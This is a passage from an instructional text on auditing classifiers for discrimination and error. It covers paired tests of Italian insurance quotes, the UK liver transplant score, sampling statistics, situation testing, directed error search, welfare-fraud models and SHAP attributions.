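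| Pair | Median difference, cheapest quote | Median difference, mean of five cheapest | Pairs within €5, mean of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Rome rather than Milan | €10 | €7 | 5% |
| Born in Naples rather than Milan | €27 | €53 | 6% |
| Born in Romania rather than Milan | €17 | €39 | 9% |
| Born in Ghana rather than Milan | €57 | €84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos rather than Milan | €56 | €78 | 6% |
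| Female rather than male | €0 | €0 | 39% |
| Identical queries | €0 | €0 | 89% |

The gender row shows why an auditor should look at all the differences, not just the median. The median was zero, but far fewer gender pairs than identical queries had quotes within €5 of each other. For the mean of the five cheapest quotes, the middle 90% of differences between women and men ran from −€173 to +€187, compared with −€6 to +€11 for identical queries. Gender did affect the quotes, sometimes in women's favour and sometimes in men's.

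Some of the difference in quotes came from which companies the website listed. Among the 5% of pairs in which the cheapest quote most favoured the man, the company that gave him that quote was missing from the woman's results 84% of the time. Comparing prices from a single company would not have revealed this.

In December 2020 the researchers also submitted 288 of the profiles directly to one insurer's website, to check whether the comparison site was creating the differences. There the median surcharge for being born in Ghana or Laos rather than Milan was €213, and in the most extreme 5% of pairs it was about €1,100 or more. Having learned to drive under different rules abroad would not justify the surcharge, because the insurer's form recorded when the driver had arrived in Italy, and the invented drivers had arrived two years before getting their licence. The insurer is also unlikely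 to have had enough claims from citizens of Laos to estimate their risk, since only 69 of them lived in Italy at the time.

The paper doesn't name the insurers. A journalist who repeated the method for AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace* identified four and asked them for an explanation, and two replied. Genertel denied using birthplace to set prices and said that "non-real data" produces a profile with no match in its databases, which can change the price. The researchers answered that any genuine driver who wasn't in those databases would then get an invalid quote. Genertel's explanation is also weak because the Milan-born drivers were invented too, so a failed database search should have affected both drivers in each pair.

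The other insurer, Mps, said that people who live away from their birthplace drive less and on quieter roads, and so have fewer accidents. By that reasoning alone, drivers born abroad should get a discount, since they all live away from their birthplace. The audit found a surcharge for them, but its main figures combine several companies, so they don't show whether Mps adds one.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the study in January 2024 with 7,680 queries. The median increase in the cheapest quote, compared with a driver born in Milan, was €125 for a driver born in Morocco and €103 for one born in China. When the team repeated identical queries, 98% of the results agreed to within €5. Birthplace therefore still affected prices more than three years later, but readers can't tell whether the surcharges had grown, because the team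 tested different foreign countries from those in the original study.

Neither study can measure how much Italian drivers overpay as a group, because the invented profiles cover every combination of attributes equally, including very bad claim histories that are rare among real drivers.

### The British liver transplant score

Since 2018, the British health service has used a formula to help decide who is offered a liver from a deceased donor. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as the difference between a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant from a particular donor and their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. Staff offer the liver to the suitable patient with the highest score. There is no fixed threshold, so whether a score is high enough depends on who else is waiting.

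Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient with cystic fibrosis, was among the people who exposed problems with the score. Narayanan and colleagues recount from a *Financial Times* investigation that she learned of it by accident, and that when she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found a public web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. She could enter a patient's details and read the result without understanding the statistics, and by doing so she came to see that the score was biased against younger patients. The calculator is a copy of the score rather than the live system, so a finding from it still needs checking against real offers.

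Harrison also worked on a more systematic test. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease and calculated each patient's score with and without liver cancer. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Nobody would expect a tumour to lengthen a patient's life, so this was a test of direction as well as a paired test.

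The score failed the test because adding cancer raised the predicted survival without a transplant, with a relative effect of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several. Because the score subtracts this prediction, patients with cancer appeared to benefit less and became less likely to receive an offer.

The same pattern appeared in real patients' records. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). An auditor would need the simulation to explain this pattern and the records to show that patients came to harm.

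Narayanan and colleagues trace the fault to the use of separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different groups of people. Documents from NHS Blood and Transplant support this. The reference patient for the cancer model was a 57-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 22, while the other model's was a 51-year-old man with a level of 62. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver is failing, so if these men were typical of their groups, the cancer model was fitted to people whose livers were working much better. Ticking the cancer box moved a patient from one model to the other. Each model could look sensible by itself, and the problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

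The age problem has a different cause. The score counts survival only up to five years, so it leaves out most of the decades a younger patient might gain from a new liver. *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) combined records from an Edinburgh transplant unit with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317, compared with 706 for those aged 25 to 49, although standard measures of liver disease showed no difference in severity. Predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same, at 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger. Without a transplant, it was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger.

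According to agediscrimination.info, NHS Blood and Transplant responded to criticism over age by saying that it makes tough choices to save as many lives as possible. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found the scheme saved more lives than the regional system it replaced, though they suspect that part of the gain came from moving to a national list. A fall in total deaths doesn't refute the criticism, because a scheme can save more people overall while ranking some people wrongly.

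Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, surgeons and liver specialists from Leeds and King's College Hospital, also defended the score in a letter, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). A reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' article summarises one of the letter's arguments, which is that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This might justify giving such patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why a patient should live longer with a tumour than without one if nothing else differs.

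A 2022 revision corrected the bias against patients with cancer but kept the five-year limit. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked the scheme's reviewers to give more weight to the years gained beyond that limit.

### Rows that describe nobody

Genertel's complaint about unreal profiles was a weak defence in that case, but auditors do commonly create such profiles by mistake. When an auditor changes only one value, the new row may describe a person who is very rare or can't exist. The Italian researchers dealt with the clearest example by removing the 18-year-olds in powerful cars. Starting from real records also helps, because at least one row in each pair then describes a real person.

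A subtler error is to edit one feature without updating another that depends on it. Suppose the debt ratio is the share of income that goes to debt payments. Ana earns 45 thousand and has a ratio of 30%, so she pays 13.5 thousand a year. If her income rose to 50 thousand and her payments stayed the same, her ratio would fall to 27%. Editing only her income gives a score of 0.525, while editing both features gives 0.562. Editing both also lowers her boundary from 47.5 thousand to about 46.4 thousand. Ana would want the lower figure, since a raise wouldn't increase her debt payments.

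Sometimes the related change cancels the effect completely. If moving to postcode A meant a bigger mortgage that raised Ana's debt ratio from 30% to 42%, her score would be 0.475 again and the lender would still refuse her. The original paired test, which edits only the postcode, still shows whether the model uses the postcode, and that is usually what an auditor investigating discrimination wants to know. Editing both values predicts what would happen if Ana moved, which is more useful to a person deciding whether to move. The report of a test should therefore list every value that changed and explain why the others didn't.

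### Tests that can only agree with the auditor

People tend to choose tests that are likely to support what they already believe. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets such as 8, 10, 12, which always fitted because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt.

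An auditor can make the same mistake. Suppose they suspect that the loan system refuses people in postcode B who earn less than 30 thousand. They copy Ana's row, enter incomes of 10, 15, 20 and 25 thousand, and get four refusals. These results fit the suspicion, but it is too narrow. With Ana's other features, the system refuses everyone in postcode B up to 47.5 thousand and everyone in postcode A up to 32.5 thousand. The auditor could have discovered the additional refusals only by testing cases outside the suspicion, such as an income of 40 thousand in postcode B or 25 thousand in postcode A.

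Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987) that testing cases that fit the hypothesis is often a sensible strategy. It fails in Wason's task because the students' guesses were narrower than the true rule, but it works well when a guess is too broad. For example, an auditor who believed that the system refused everyone in postcode B could disprove this by entering Ben, who lives there and gets his loan. Since auditors can't know in advance whether their guess is too narrow or too broad, they should test both cases that fit it and cases that don't.

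It also helps to write down the expected result before running the model. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a study in which 14 physicians examined a heartbeat classifier. When they saw a display of which parts of the heartbeat had mattered most to the model, they often abandoned their first assessment and looked for reasons the model's wrong answer might be right. When they could edit the heartbeat and compare the new output with their expectations, they formed and tested hypotheses about the model. The study was small and used heart traces rather than tables, but an auditor looking at a surprising loan decision is also tempted to explain it away.

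### The objection to flipping race or sex

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019) that paired tests of race rest on a mistake. Such a test seems to require that a researcher can switch a person's race and keep everything else about the person the same. In her view, race is a social category, made up partly of the ways a society treats people and of the neighbourhoods, schools and jobs that result. An auditor who holds all of those fixed may be switching little more than a label. She also argues that deciding whether a difference in treatment is discrimination requires an account of what the category means and why the treatment is wrong, which no experiment can supply. With Lily Hu, she made a similar argument about sex in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*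 (2020).

Suppose the loan model's form has a field for sex that the model ignores, and that Ana has only 4 years in her job because she took three years out to care for a child and then had to start somewhere new. Changing "female" to "male" leaves her score at 0.475. If the auditor also gives back the three years, she has 7 years in her job, her score rises to 0.690 and she gets the loan. The auditor can't work out from the formula whether to compare Ana with a man who took the same break or with a man who, like most fathers, didn't take one. That choice depends on what the auditor thinks sex discrimination is.

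One reply to this objection is that the test needn't change anyone's race or sex. D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011) that researchers study the effect of what a decision-maker perceives. For example, an experimenter can change the name on a job application without changing the applicant. This reply fits classifiers especially well because the model receives only the value in a field, which an auditor can change exactly. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model's response to that value still reflects the social history in its training records.

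Maya Sen and Omar Wasow offered another reply in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016). They accept that race has many parts and suggest studying the ones researchers can vary, such as a name or a neighbourhood. An auditor following this approach would change a stated group of features together and report the result as the effect of that group. Ana's sex and career break could form one such group. Someone still has to choose which features belong in it, but the choice is visible, so others can dispute it.

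The objection matters less when the rule concerns the field itself. Fabris and colleagues required that a quote stay the same when only the sensitive feature changes, and they chose this standard because it matched the regulations. The European guidelines forbid pricing by gender but allow pricing by engine size, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars. A paired test is the right way to look for a breach of such a rule, and it doesn't require settling what gender is.

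The objection is much stronger against an auditor who finds no difference and concludes that the system is fair. If changing a field doesn't change the output, the model doesn't respond to that field in the rows tested. Career breaks, postcodes or other proxies could still put one group at a disadvantage, and the auditor can find that out only by comparing groups of real cases.

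## Testing with randomly sampled cases

To compare groups of real cases, an auditor needs records chosen without regard to their results. The auditor defines a population, draws cases from it at random, and judges each one before seeing the classifier's prediction. The auditor then compares each prediction with the recorded outcome, counts the errors, and calculates how much the count could vary by chance.

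### Naming the population and drawing the cases

The population is the set of cases that the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every application the lender decided last year. The auditor should write down this definition, including dates and exclusions, before drawing the sample. The auditor then numbers the cases and uses a computer to select some at random.

Some people appear in the records more than once, and five applications from one person are weaker evidence than one application from each of five people. When the Department for Work and Pensions analysed its model for Universal Credit advances, it kept one randomly chosen request per claimant. This slightly changes what the results describe, because a claimant with five requests counts the same as a claimant with one.

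A "random case" button draws from whatever file the developers loaded. In the census demonstration by Wexler and colleagues, the file held 500 records from a test set, so it would have included about 10 members of a group making up 2% of the population.

If the button draws cases from the training data, the model will usually look better than it is, because the developers fitted it to those cases. A flexible model can memorise odd cases that it would get wrong if they were new.

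Curated data cause a different problem, because the mix of cases in the file can differ from the mix in real use. Suppose 10% of applicants would default, but the developers balanced their file so that half the records are defaulters, a common way to help a model learn a rare class. The model refuses 80% of defaulters and 20% of people who would repay. In a random draw from the balanced file, 80% of the refusals are correct. Among 1,000 real applicants, the same model refuses 80 of the 100 defaulters and 180 of the 900 others, so only 31% of its refusals are correct.

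### Judging each case before seeing the prediction

An auditor who sees "refuse, 0.475" before reading Ana's details tends to look for reasons to refuse her. The interface should therefore hide the score and the decision, along with the recorded outcome, until the auditor has judged the case.

The Department for Work and Pensions takes a similar precaution with benefit advances. It mixes flagged requests with randomly chosen ones and describes this as a protection against human bias. Some bias may remain, since staff who know that a request was sent to them for checking may already expect fraud. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* noted that an internal assessment from February 2024 did not discuss automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests. The magazine asked the department whether it had looked into this but received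 no reply before publication.

Auditors also make mistakes. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, asked 48 people to check a program that sorted messages by topic. Participants' firm judgments matched the original records 94% of the time when they marked a topic as right, but only 77% of the time when they marked one as wrong, so nearly a quarter of these reported errors may not have been errors. Loans are even harder to judge, because nobody can tell from five numbers whether a person will repay.

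Blind judgements are still useful for finding errors in the records. Suppose the prediction and the recorded outcome disagree in 8 of 100 sampled loans, and the auditor's blind judgement matched the prediction in 5 of those 8. The auditor should check the files for these 5 first, because a clerk may have entered the repayment wrongly.

### Recorded outcomes that are wrong or missing

If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make errors in 5% of cases. Random mistakes mostly add noise, but mistakes that follow a pattern are worse. For benefit advances, the recorded outcome is a staff member's decision to refuse payment. If staff were quicker to refuse one group, the records would show more fraud in that group, and a model that flagged its members more often would look accurate. A larger sample would not correct this bias, and would make the auditor more confident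 in the wrong answer.

Outcomes can also be missing, and in lending they are missing for everyone the model refused. Suppose the model approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repaid. If all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the model was right in 940 cases, or 94%. If they would all have repaid, it was right in only 540, or 54%. Reading more of the records can't narrow this range.

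The lender could narrow the range by lending to a small random sample of the refused applicants. If it lent to 50 of the 400 and 30 repaid, the best estimate is that 60% of all 400 would have repaid. By that estimate, the model was right about 540 approvals and 160 refusals, or 70% of cases. With only 50 test loans, the plausible range for this figure is about 65% to 76%. The experiment costs the lender money and may leave some borrowers with debts they can't pay, so an outside auditor can seldom insist on it.

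Checking benefit requests costs less than making test loans. Because staff also examine requests chosen at random, the department has outcomes that don't depend on the model's output. An auditor should ask whether a similar random sample exists before estimating an overall error rate.

### How many cases are enough

If a classifier's true error rate is r, the chance that an auditor finds no errors in 100 random cases is (1 − r)^100. That chance is 5% when r is 2.95%. Statisticians call 2.95% the 95% upper bound on the error rate for a sample of 100 with no errors. For n cases with no errors, the bound is roughly 3/n. It is 14% after 20 cases and 1% after 300.

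When the sample does contain errors, the auditor should report a range. For an observed rate r in n cases, with c = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(r + c²/2n ± c√(r(1 − r)/n + c²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + c²/n).

If an auditor finds 12 errors in 200 randomly sampled cases, the observed error rate is 6% and the 95% confidence interval is 3.5% to 10.2%. A lender that promised an error rate below 5% might have kept its promise, or its true rate might be as high as about 10%. To halve the width of the interval, the auditor needs about four times as many cases.

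A sample can also miss a group completely. If 2% of applicants belong to the group, the chance that 50 random cases include at least one member is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. The auditor needs 149 cases to raise this to 95%. Finding an error within the group takes a larger sample. If the model misjudges a fifth of the group, these errors make up 0.4% of all cases, and the auditor needs 748 cases to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

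Comparing two groups takes more cases than most people expect. Let a and b be the true approval rates and m their average. The number needed in each group is

n = (1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)))² ÷ (a − b)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the groups have the same rate, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the difference if it exists.

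| True approval rates | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 97 |
| 60% and 50% | 388 |
| 60% and 55% | 1,534 |
| 60% and 58% | about 9,500 |

An auditor with 50 cases per group who finds no clear difference between them has therefore learned little about a gap of ten points.

Comparing many groups increases the chance of a false positive. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real differences exist, the chance that at least one will look significant is 64%. The auditor should therefore list the groups to compare in the plan before drawing the sample, and can check any unexpected gap on a fresh sample.

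### Small groups and stratified samples

The auditor would have to draw about 19,400 applications at random to get 388 from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a chosen number at random from each.

Suppose the lender had 50,000 applicants last year, of whom 1,000 had recently arrived in the country. The auditor draws 150 new arrivals and 150 of the other 49,000. The model is wrong about 30 of the new arrivals (20%) and 9 of the others (6%). A simple random sample of 300 would have contained about 6 new arrivals, too few to show this difference.

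Adding up the results gives 39 errors in 300 cases, or 13%, which is badly wrong as an estimate for all applicants, because new arrivals make up half the sample but only 2% of the population. The auditor has to weight each error rate by the size of its stratum:

0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 6% = 6.3%.

Each new arrival in the sample represents about 7 applicants, and each of the others represents about 327. Auditors need these weights to estimate the overall rate, so the log should record the stratum and its size with every case.

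Splitting the sample this way shows more about the small group but makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. With 300 cases, the margin of error on the overall rate is about ±3.7 percentage points, compared with ±2.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. An auditor who mainly wants the overall rate should therefore draw fewer cases from the small group.

Instead of stratifying by groups of people, an auditor could stratify applications by score, to draw extra cases close to the threshold, or by decision, to include enough refusals even if the lender makes few. With any of these strata, the auditor needs to apply the sampling weights to estimate a figure for the whole population.

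### What a sample shows about proxies

The loan model has no field for ethnicity, so an auditor can't run a paired test on ethnicity. By editing the postcode, the auditor can learn that an address in postcode B lowers the sum z by 0.6, but not which ethnic groups live there.

Suppose that 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in postcode B. The postcode term then lowers the first group's average z by 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second group's by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The model therefore lowers the first group's average by 0.24 more, even though ethnicity is not one of its inputs. A sample of real applicants can reveal this if the auditor knows their ethnicity and postcode.

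The number of refusals the postcode term causes depends on how many applicants are close to the threshold. If 10% of applicants in each group and area are close enough for the postcode to decide the outcome, the model refuses 6% of the first group and 2% of the second because of their address. If 76% of each group would have got a loan without the postcode term, the approval rates become 70% and 74%.

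By the formula above, detecting that gap would take nearly 2,000 cases per group. The auditor also couldn't tell the cause from the gap alone, because a difference in incomes could produce the same two rates. To check, the auditor can change the postcodes in the sampled rows so that everyone is outside postcode B, then resubmit them. If both rates rise to 76%, the postcode accounts for the whole difference. If a gap remains, the auditor has to look at the other features too.

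Records often lack the information needed for this comparison. The Department for Work and Pensions compares groups on a characteristic only if at least 70% of claimants have answered the question about it, because people who skip the question may differ from those who answer. It could still compare claimants by age, because the claim form asks for a date of birth.

When auditors use a substitute for the missing characteristic, the gap between groups tends to look smaller. Suppose a system flags 20% of disabled people and 10% of everyone else, and the auditor knows only who reported an illness. If 80% of the people who reported an illness are disabled, compared with 10% of those who didn't, the system will flag 18% of the first group and 11% of the second. The auditor would measure a gap of seven percentage points instead of ten.

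### Situation testing

Group averages don't show whether one applicant fared worse than similar people. Situation testing looks for those people in the records. The auditor takes a case and finds the k most similar real cases in a favoured group and the k most similar in the group that may be at a disadvantage. The case's discrimination score is

(approvals among the k favoured neighbours ÷ k) − (approvals among the k other neighbours ÷ k).

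Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti (2025), in *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC*, describe a screen showing this comparison for a model that predicts high or low income. They used five neighbours from each group and treated a score above 0.2 as a sign of unfairness, but only for people in subgroups that a separate check had identified as at risk. One such subgroup was white women with a two-year associate degree who worked more than 50 hours a week. The model predicted a low income for all of these women, but for only 32% of white men with the same degree and hours.

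One married woman in her fifties, who worked in medical services, had a discrimination score of 0.8. The classifier had predicted a high income for four more people among her five white male neighbours than among her other five neighbours. The screen coloured every value that differed from hers. Some of the men differed in age, occupation or type of employer, and most of the other neighbours differed in age. Lenders and colleagues leave it to a human expert to decide whether these differences justify the predictions.

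Five neighbours is a small sample. If half the people in both groups got a positive decision, independently of each other, the score would exceed 0.2 by chance in 17% of cases. With 20 neighbours this falls to about 8%, but the added neighbours resemble the applicant less. In a small group, even the nearest neighbour may not resemble the applicant closely.

The auditor also has to define "similar". In raw numbers, differences of £5,000 in income, five points in debt ratio and five years in a job all count as a distance of 5, although they change the loan model's z by 0.2, 0.25 and 1.5. Auditors usually divide each feature by its spread so that the units don't matter.

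Choosing which features to include is harder. Suppose 60% of Ana's ethnic group live in postcode B, and her nearest neighbours closely match her income, debt ratio, job history and clean record. If the auditor leaves the postcode out of the distance, about three of her five neighbours from her own group will live in postcode B and be refused, as will about one of the five from the other group. The approval rates are then 40% and 80%, so the discrimination score is 0.4. If the auditor requires neighbours to share her postcode, all ten are refused and the score is zero. Whether the postcode belongs in the comparison depends on whether a lender may legitimately use it, and the auditor has to settle that before searching for neighbours.

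### Directed against random selection

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare errors. Trendall reported about 7,000 rejections over three years, which suggests that staff reject about one request flagged by the benefits model for every 600 advances the department pays. An auditor would learn nothing about such requests from most of a random sample. Directed selection instead picks the cases most likely to contain an error.

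Groce and colleagues compared several ways of choosing test cases. They trained classifiers on newsgroup posts, news stories and emails, then chose 5 to 25 messages for a user to check. One method picked the messages with the lowest confidence, which is the probability the classifier gave its chosen label. Another picked those least like the training data, and a third picked messages that lacked the most informative words.

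The best methods for selecting test cases found at least three times as many errors as random selection. One news classifier mislabeled only 3.5% of stories overall, but 63% of the low-confidence stories selected for testing. Choosing typical examples of each topic usually did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse, because even poor classifiers get typical cases right.

But low-confidence selection did not work for errors that the classifier made with high confidence. Selecting messages unlike the training data found significantly more of these errors than random selection did in three of the six combinations of data and algorithm. For the loan model, a low-confidence search would find applicants like Ana, whose score is close to 0.5. It would miss the applicant whose income was given to the model in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, because that applicant's score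 is almost exactly 1.

The 48 participants then tried the methods themselves. None was a computer science student, and they had ten minutes with each version of the program to find errors among 200 messages, of which the classifier had mislabelled about 30. They found an average of 12.2 errors when the program pointed out low-confidence messages, 10.3 when it pointed out unusual ones and 10.0 when it pointed out those without informative words. Left to choose for themselves, they found 6.5. (That last condition was the participants' own judgement, so the study with users didn't test random selection.)

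One of the hardest errors was a short question about a religious charity, which the classifier had labeled as computers with high confidence. Of the participants who had it in their set, 19 of 23 found it when the program highlighted messages without informative words, but only 9 of 24 did when it highlighted low-confidence messages. An auditor should therefore use more than one method. Looking for cases without informative words may not suit tables, since Groce and colleagues warn that the method could be impractical when a classifier has few features.

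People can also search for errors without a list of suggestions. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to submit web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each error, with the largest bonuses for errors the classifier made most confidently. One classifier detected hate speech and another detected adult content, so the data weren't tabular here either.

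Their hate speech example gives the clearest reason for such a search. If 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, an auditor would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss. They would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | Errors among pages workers submitted | Errors in a stratified random sample |
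|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

The comparison sample had equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's score, so it included more uncertain cases than a simple random sample would. The workers were still better at finding errors, and about a quarter of the errors they found were harmful pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with complete confidence. Most errors in the comparison sample were on pages that scored close to the decision threshold.

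Attenberg and colleagues needed several attempts to get the incentives right. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than missed hate speech. The researchers then set a separate task for each kind of error. Auditors of a loan model also have to choose which errors to ask for, and "find mistakes" is too vague an instruction if their main concern is people who were wrongly refused.

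In a later variant, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), workers saw a simple rule that approximated how the model reached its confident predictions, and tried to find a case that contradicted it. For the loan model, the rule might be "approve anyone with an income above 80 thousand and no prior default". The auditor would search past loans for borrowers who fitted the rule but defaulted. This is harder than finding web pages, because anyone can see what a page contains, while the correct prediction for a loan is unknown until the borrower repays or defaults.

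None of these searches measures how often a model is wrong. The 27% describes the pages that workers chose to submit, and it would rise if they got better at the game. An auditor with time for 400 cases might draw 300 at random, use the other 100 for directed search, and keep the two counts separate. The auditor could then estimate the error rate from the random cases and use the directed search to find errors that the random cases would probably miss.

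### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Britain

Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and its training data, far more access than most outsiders get, and published their analysis in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model took 315 inputs, including language skills, which are an obvious proxy for having migrated to the Netherlands. The journalists found that being a woman, being a parent or having poor Dutch raised a person's score.

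The 12,707 records in the training data described people the city had already investigated, so they were not a random sample of recipients. If investigators had concentrated on single mothers, for example, single mothers would be over-represented in the data, and so would any fraud found among them. An auditor could use such records to study how the model responds to its inputs, but would need a random sample of all recipients to estimate how often it wrongly flags someone.

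The British benefits department has the model, the full records and a control group, but outsiders see only what it releases. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's February 2024 assessment through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly reported that the department had found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what staff then decided. Redactions hid which groups the model flagged more often. The department had not analysed race or sex.

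According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. The assessment the DWP published in July 2025 covered requests made between April 2024 and March 2025.

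For each characteristic, the department compared the other groups with the largest one. It applied its 0.80 to 1.25 range as well as a significance test, because in a very large sample even trivial differences are statistically significant. This is sensible, but the result can depend on which outcome the analyst counts. If a lender approved 61% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio of approval rates would be 0.82, which is within the range, but the ratio of refusal rates (50% to 39%) would be 1.28, which is outside it.

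The department regards it as a good sign when the model flags a group more often and staff also confirm more of those referrals. It found this pattern for couples, people who reported an illness, and claimants under 35 (compared with those aged 35 to 44). The assessment is inconsistent on nationality. The department reports equal rejection rates for UK and non-UK nationals in its results, but its conclusions list non-UK nationals among the groups whose referrals were less likely to be correct.

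Two groups can have equal confirmation rates but bear unequal burdens. If a model flags 200 people in one group of 10,000 claimants and 400 in another group of the same size, and staff confirm 30% of referrals in both, the model is equally accurate about the people it flags. But it sends 140 honest claimants for checks in the first group and 280 in the second. The department reports that flagged requests which staff then approve take a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically. The harm is therefore probably small for most people, although the median doesn't show how long the longest delays are. Comparing confirmation rates also leaves out fraud that the model missed, because the rates cover only flagged requests.

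Big Brother Watch and the department disagree about what the measured characteristics represent. The campaign group's report, *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, treats nationality, relationship status and reported illness as proxies for ethnicity, marital status and disability. The department says they can't stand in for any legally protected characteristic, since a couple who claim together may not be married and an illness may not amount to a disability. The proxies are inexact, but an imperfect proxy usually understates a difference, so the mismatch justifies collecting better data but not dismissing the gaps.

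In 2026 the department is trialling a model that selects claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. IBTimes UK reports that these reviews have saved £1.7 billion, by the department's count, and that some of the model's criteria will stay confidential. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error, so most reviewed claimants go through a review that finds nothing wrong.

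An auditor could test whether claims chosen by the model contain errors more often than claims chosen at random, without knowing the confidential criteria. The department could choose some claims each way during the same months and not tell reviewers which were which. If the error rate were 21% among the randomly chosen claims and 30% among the model's, reviewing about 370 of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the model's rate with last year's 21% would be weaker evidence, because the claims and the reviewers may have changed since.

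## Using feature attributions and similar cases to direct an audit

An auditor who finds a surprising decision has to choose which inputs to test. The loan model has only five features, so the auditor can edit each in turn, but Rotterdam's welfare model had 315. Explanation software can shorten the search by listing the features that raised or lowered a score, or by showing similar past cases. The auditor can use either to form hypotheses about the model, then test them by entering inputs.

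### What an attribution computes

A feature attribution divides one prediction's score among the input features, relative to a reference such as the average applicant. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together.

The software starts from the reference and switches its values to Ana's one feature at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output. Because the changes can depend on the order of the switches, SHAP averages them over every possible order. With n features, feature i receives

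φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the output when the features in S have Ana's values and the rest have reference values. The attributions add up to the difference between the output for Ana and the reference output.

Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 thousand, a debt ratio of 30% and 5 years in the job, 10% of applicants have a prior default, and 30% live in postcode B. The average z is then 0.74, and Ana's is −0.1. The formula for z only adds terms, so the order makes no difference, and each feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by Ana's value minus the average. The attribution is 0.04 × (45 − 50) = −0.20 for her income and −0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = −0.42 for her postcode. It is −0.30 for her years in the job, 0 for her debt ratio,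 and +0.08 for her clean record. The attributions add up to −0.84, which is Ana's z minus the average z.

The order does matter if the software explains the score p instead. A z of 0.74 gives a score of 0.677, compared with Ana's 0.475. Switching the postcode first lowers the score by 0.098, and switching it last lowers it by 0.104. The difference can be much larger in a model whose features interact strongly. Five features have only 120 possible orders, but with hundreds of features the software has to sample the orders or use a shortcut suited to the type of model. The auditor should check whether the attributions refer to z or p, because −0.42 on the scale of z doesn't mean that p falls by 42 percentage points.

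### Asking for the reference

Ana's attributions change when the software compares her with different people. Suppose residents of postcode B match the overall averages in everything but their address. Suppose also that approved applicants average an income of 60 thousand, a debt ratio of 25% and 7 years in the job, and that 5% of them have a prior default and 20% live in postcode B.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with postcode B residents | Compared with approved applicants |
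|---|---|---|---|
| Reference z | 0.74 | 0.32 | 2.09 |
| Income | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| Debt ratio | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Years in job | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| Prior default | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.04 |
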